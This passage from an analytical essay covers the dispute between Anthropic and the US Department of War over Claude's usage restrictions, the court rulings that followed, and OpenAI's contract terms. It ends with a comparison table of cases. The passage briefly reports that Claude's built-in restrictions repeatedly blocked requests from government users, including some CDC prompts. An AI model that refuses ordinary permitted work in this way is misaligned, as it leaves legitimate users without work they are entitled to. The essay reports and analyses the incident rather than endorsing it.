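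In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. In a January email, Amodei said that Anthropic based its proposals on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and did not mean to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations.

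The department held that the law already limits what it may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had suggested in December that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If that is accurate, a military's objection would be understandable, because a commander facing an incoming attack can't wait for a company's answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

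On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed in early March. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the February announcements, according to *Judge* (2026), an AP report published by Fortune.

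Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law Hegseth used was aimed at covert sabotage, but Anthropic had negotiated openly. She also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result in a separate case about a designation under a different law. It ruled two to one that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had given less weight to one such incident, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some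 prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both courts ruled on what the government may do to a supplier that disagrees with it, not on how much human control an autonomous weapon needs.

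Anthropic and the two judges in the majority both relied on the fact that nobody can fully predict what a model will do. Anthropic saw this as a reason to keep people in control of lethal force, while the judges saw it as a reason to let the government be wary of the supplier. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

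### What OpenAI agreed with the department

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a contract that lets the department use the AI system for "all lawful purposes". The department may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or to make other high-stakes decisions that the same rules require a human to approve. The contract cites the department's Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

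In Kaplow's terms, this is a standard, and the customer largely decides what it means. The department wrote the directive and can revise it. OpenAI believes its contract locks in the current rules, but Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this appears to be wrong. If they are right, the department could relax its policy next year and the contract would then require less human control. Anthropic's prohibition would have stayed the same until Anthropic agreed to change it.

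OpenAI has the advantage in enforcement. It provides its models only through the cloud and runs its own safety software, including classifiers that check how the department uses its models. It criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, which fairly describes Anthropic's position with Claude Gov. But a classifier can't measure how carefully an officer checked a list of targets.

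The two companies' general policies also provide for government customers. Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some of them if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate. OpenAI requires approval for national security uses. Each company can therefore decide which customers to accept and on what terms. With a customer that has the department's bargaining power, however, the company may only be able to refuse the contract.

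Outsiders can rarely examine these exceptions. The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and many of the 400-plus pages it obtained were heavily redacted, as Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Unlike a social worker, who can read the usage policy for a note-taking tool, people who might be under surveillance usually can't read the contract that limits it.

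Even full compliance with Anthropic's limits might not have provided adequate human oversight. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare keeps a person in the decision, but it doesn't ensure that the person has the time and information to reject a wrong target. The experiments on wrong AI advice give little reason to assume that the person would reject one.

| | Whisper in hospitals | Kumma | Draft One | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
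|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the use foreseen? | Broadly, as a high-risk domain | Yes, as a product for minors | Yes, by the integrator | Yes, by both sides |
| Was there an instruction? | Yes, to avoid high-risk uses and to test first | A ban on harmful content, but no reviewer | Yes, written by the integrator and built into the software | Yes, a contractual ban on two uses |
| Did it reach the people concerned? | The integrator knew of the failure; unclear for doctors | It was in the integrator's terms; parents probably never saw it | Yes | Yes |
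| Was it followed? | Arguably not | No | Officers must sign, but deleted drafts hide how well they check | Unknown, because Anthropic could not observe use |
| Would following it have been enough? | Probably, but doctors would have lost a useful tool | Unclear, because the ban gave no steps to follow | Unknown, because nobody has measured the catch rate | Disputed, and doubtful without time and information for the person in control |
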